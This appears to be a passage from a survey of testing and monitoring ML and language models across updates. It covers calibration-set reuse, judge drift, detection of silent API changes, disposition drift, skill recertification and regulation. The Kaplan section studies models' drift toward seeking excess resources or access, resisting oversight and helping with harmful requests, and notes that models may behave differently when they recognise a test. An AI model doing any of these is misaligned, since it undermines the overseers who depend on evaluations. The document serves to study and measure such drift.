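Anytime-valid guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through detectors with such guarantees, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The harm in that study came from the automatic response to alarms. The paper recommends counting how often a detector raises an alarm on clean data before relying on it.

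### How calibration and audit sets wear out

Labels are expensive, so teams want to reuse them. Reusing a calibration set for many predictions by the same model causes little trouble. The usual conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and Balinsky and Balinsky (2025), in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?*, replace it with one for the set at hand. A non-negative score divided by its true average is an e-value, which gives

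P(score ≥ average score / α) ≤ α

On CIFAR-10, the score was one minus the probability of the correct label, and it averaged 0.158 over 5,000 calibration cases. Adding 0.02 gives 0.178, an upper limit on the true average with 98% confidence. For α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.178/0.2, or 0.89. With 98% confidence, the prediction sets contain the right answer at least 80% of the time, as long as the data stay the same.

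This guarantee is so cautious that 90% coverage would require a threshold of 1.78, above the highest possible score, and every set would contain all ten labels. With 5,000 cases, the ordinary method's coverage has a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, so raising its threshold slightly would serve the same purpose with smaller sets. After an update, the team can score the same cases again with the new version if nobody used them to train or choose that version.

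That condition gets harder to meet with every version. If 5% of an audit set leaks into the training data and the new version gets all of those cases right, a version with a true accuracy of 80% will score 81%. Choosing versions by their audit scores also inflates the chosen version's score, even without a leak. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 85%, and a team picks the one with the highest score on 1,000 cases. That score will be about 2 points too high on average if the versions' errors are unrelated, and less if they share most of their errors.

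*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that developers who learn from test results may build accidental patterns in the test data into later versions. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed that reusing test data in this way easily leads to overfitting, and proposed limiting how much each test result reveals about the data.

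In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in a system that modifies itself. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier of forest types, and the system used the same 2,000 cases to decide which changes to keep. The researchers used a separate set of 50,000 cases to check whether the accepted changes were real improvements. The table covers 30 runs of each method.

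| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False improvements, all runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best-scoring change | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| McNemar's test at 5% each time | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE (Sun and colleagues' method) | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE gives the language model only its decision to accept or reject each change, and divides the 5% among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. In the first round, its test is 25 times as lenient as the test under equal division, which probably explains much of its larger gain. Like REUSE, equal division accepted no false improvements, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra protection against learning from past decisions was necessary.

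The protection makes it harder over time for a new version to pass. Suppose two versions differ on 90 cases. To pass a single one-sided test at 5%, the new version has to do better on at least 54 of them. Under REUSE's rule, with one candidate per round, it would have to do better on 71 in the 20th round if the team had accepted two earlier updates.

An audit set also becomes less representative as the system's inputs change. In the earlier two-scanner example, testing on the old cases alone would not have revealed the fall in coverage at the new clinic. A team therefore needs to label a fresh random sample at each update as well. It can then separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new data, as Shihab and colleagues do.

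### When the judge changes too

Many companies reduce their need for human labels by having a language model grade their system's outputs. If the grading model changes, the system's scores can change even though the system hasn't. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays and found that strictness changed in all five comparisons. Agreement with human graders also changed in four of the five, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

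Li separates the two causes with a small set of outputs that people have already graded. At regular intervals, the current judge grades one of them again, and an anytime-valid test tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. A change in the company's system can't affect this gap, because the graded outputs stay the same. In 60 runs where one Gemini judge actually replaced another, the method attributed the change to the judge every time. With a stricter grading prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. But if the system and the judge get worse together, the method may attribute the whole decline to the judge.

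### Changes that nobody announced

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known early study of how models behind an API change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As Cacioli recounts, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

The first draft of that study tested only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model could fail such a test just by switching its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime", without losing any ability. Chauvin and colleagues add that the versions were known to be different, so comparing them didn't test for silent changes. But the study did measure noise and, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), reported that the same version gave a different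 answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

Newer methods use very short queries to look for any change in a model. In the hourly checks described earlier, Chauvin and colleagues compared the average log probability of each possible first token in two batches of replies. They then shuffled the replies between the batches many times, recomputing the difference each time, to test whether the original difference could be due to chance. On models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. On live endpoints, they found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

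Most API endpoints don't return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without them, by searching for prompts where two tokens are tied as the most probable first token of the response. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a small change in the weights can break the tie, after which only one token appears.

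When two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4. The probability that this happens on each of five independent prompts is about one in a thousand. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes within 23 days. The provider confirmed in its public changelog that one of these changes came from sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion.

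A dishonest provider could recognise unusual test queries and send only those to the original model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid recognisable query patterns. They compare the API's replies with those of an authentic copy that the customer runs, which requires a model with public weights.

These detectors are sensitive enough to react to changes that have no practical effect. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the audit set to check whether accuracy, calibration or coverage has changed.

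### Changes in disposition

A model can stay accurate and well calibrated while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. Kaplan calls stable tendencies like this willingness a model's disposition, and in October 2026 described a test of how they drift. It contains 30 questions about self-interest (whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs), 30 about accepting human oversight and 35 harmful requests. Each question in the first two groups has six paraphrases. Another language model classifies the replies.

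Kaplan first tested the measurement method on unchanged models by having each model answer everything twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 3 of 120 comparisons, where chance would produce about six. Comparisons between versions are paired, and they resample whole questions because the six paraphrases of a question aren't independent.

The smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest questions, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning, and 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a substantial change there could go undetected. Halving the detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

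Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The table shows the change in Qwen's share of acceptable answers about self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
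| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the answers showed steady drift, as did measurements of the network's internal state. If a company tested the model with reasoning on and later switched reasoning off to save money, the deployed model would behave very differently from the one it tested.

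The evidence comes from two small models and deliberate fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause such drift. The questions are also recognisable as tests, and a model might behave differently in real use. Kaplan found no less drift on the most test-like questions than on the others, but could not rule out this possibility.

### Can old results replace some of the retesting?

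Software built around a model may also need retesting. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied "visual skills", programs that have a model zoom in on parts of a screenshot before it clicks. A skill that helps one model may harm another, so developers need to decide whether to keep it each time the model changes.

A full retest takes two to four requests per task for each skill. Replay takes only one request per task, in which the new model looks at the image sections that the old model chose. The researchers tried both methods on two changes to larger models, from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 and from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. The table shows accuracy on new applications for each way of deciding which of four skills to keep.

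| Benchmark and model change | Keep the old decisions | Replay only | Retest on a quarter of the tasks | Retest on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Vision, Haiku to Sonnet | 83.3% | 83.3% | 79.7% | 79.3% |
| UI-Vision, Sonnet to Opus | 81.8% | 83.3% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, Haiku to Sonnet | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, Sonnet to Opus | 90.6% | 90.6% | 89.1% | 90.6% |

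Replay did at least as well as partial retesting in all four rows, but so did keeping the old decisions in three of them. Retesting is meant to catch skills that switch from helping to harming or the reverse, and no skill detectably did so. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't recommend replay as a general rule.

Even the full retest can mislead if it uses too few applications. In the first row, it kept one skill with an estimated gain of 1 point and another with no estimated effect, but on new applications they lowered Sonnet's accuracy by 5.6 and 10.4 points. Replay can underestimate the new model's accuracy when the old model zoomed in on the wrong places. In those cases, the new model was right at most 9% of the time on the stored images, but 21% to 45% of the time when it chose where to look.

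### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-based medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended updates, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application for each one. The FDA reviews the proposed performance measures and acceptance limits but does not prescribe a calibration or out-of-distribution (OOD) measure for all such devices.

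The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and providers must state the accuracy measures in the instructions for use. They must also monitor performance throughout a system's life. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act doesn't specifically require a measure of calibration or out-of-distribution detection.

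These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Companies therefore have to design much of the testing themselves. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, prompts, search ranking or document collection changes. The company compares the results with earlier ones and either accepts the change or reverses it. If the company uses the model through another company's API, the tests also need a trigger for changes that the provider doesn't announce.
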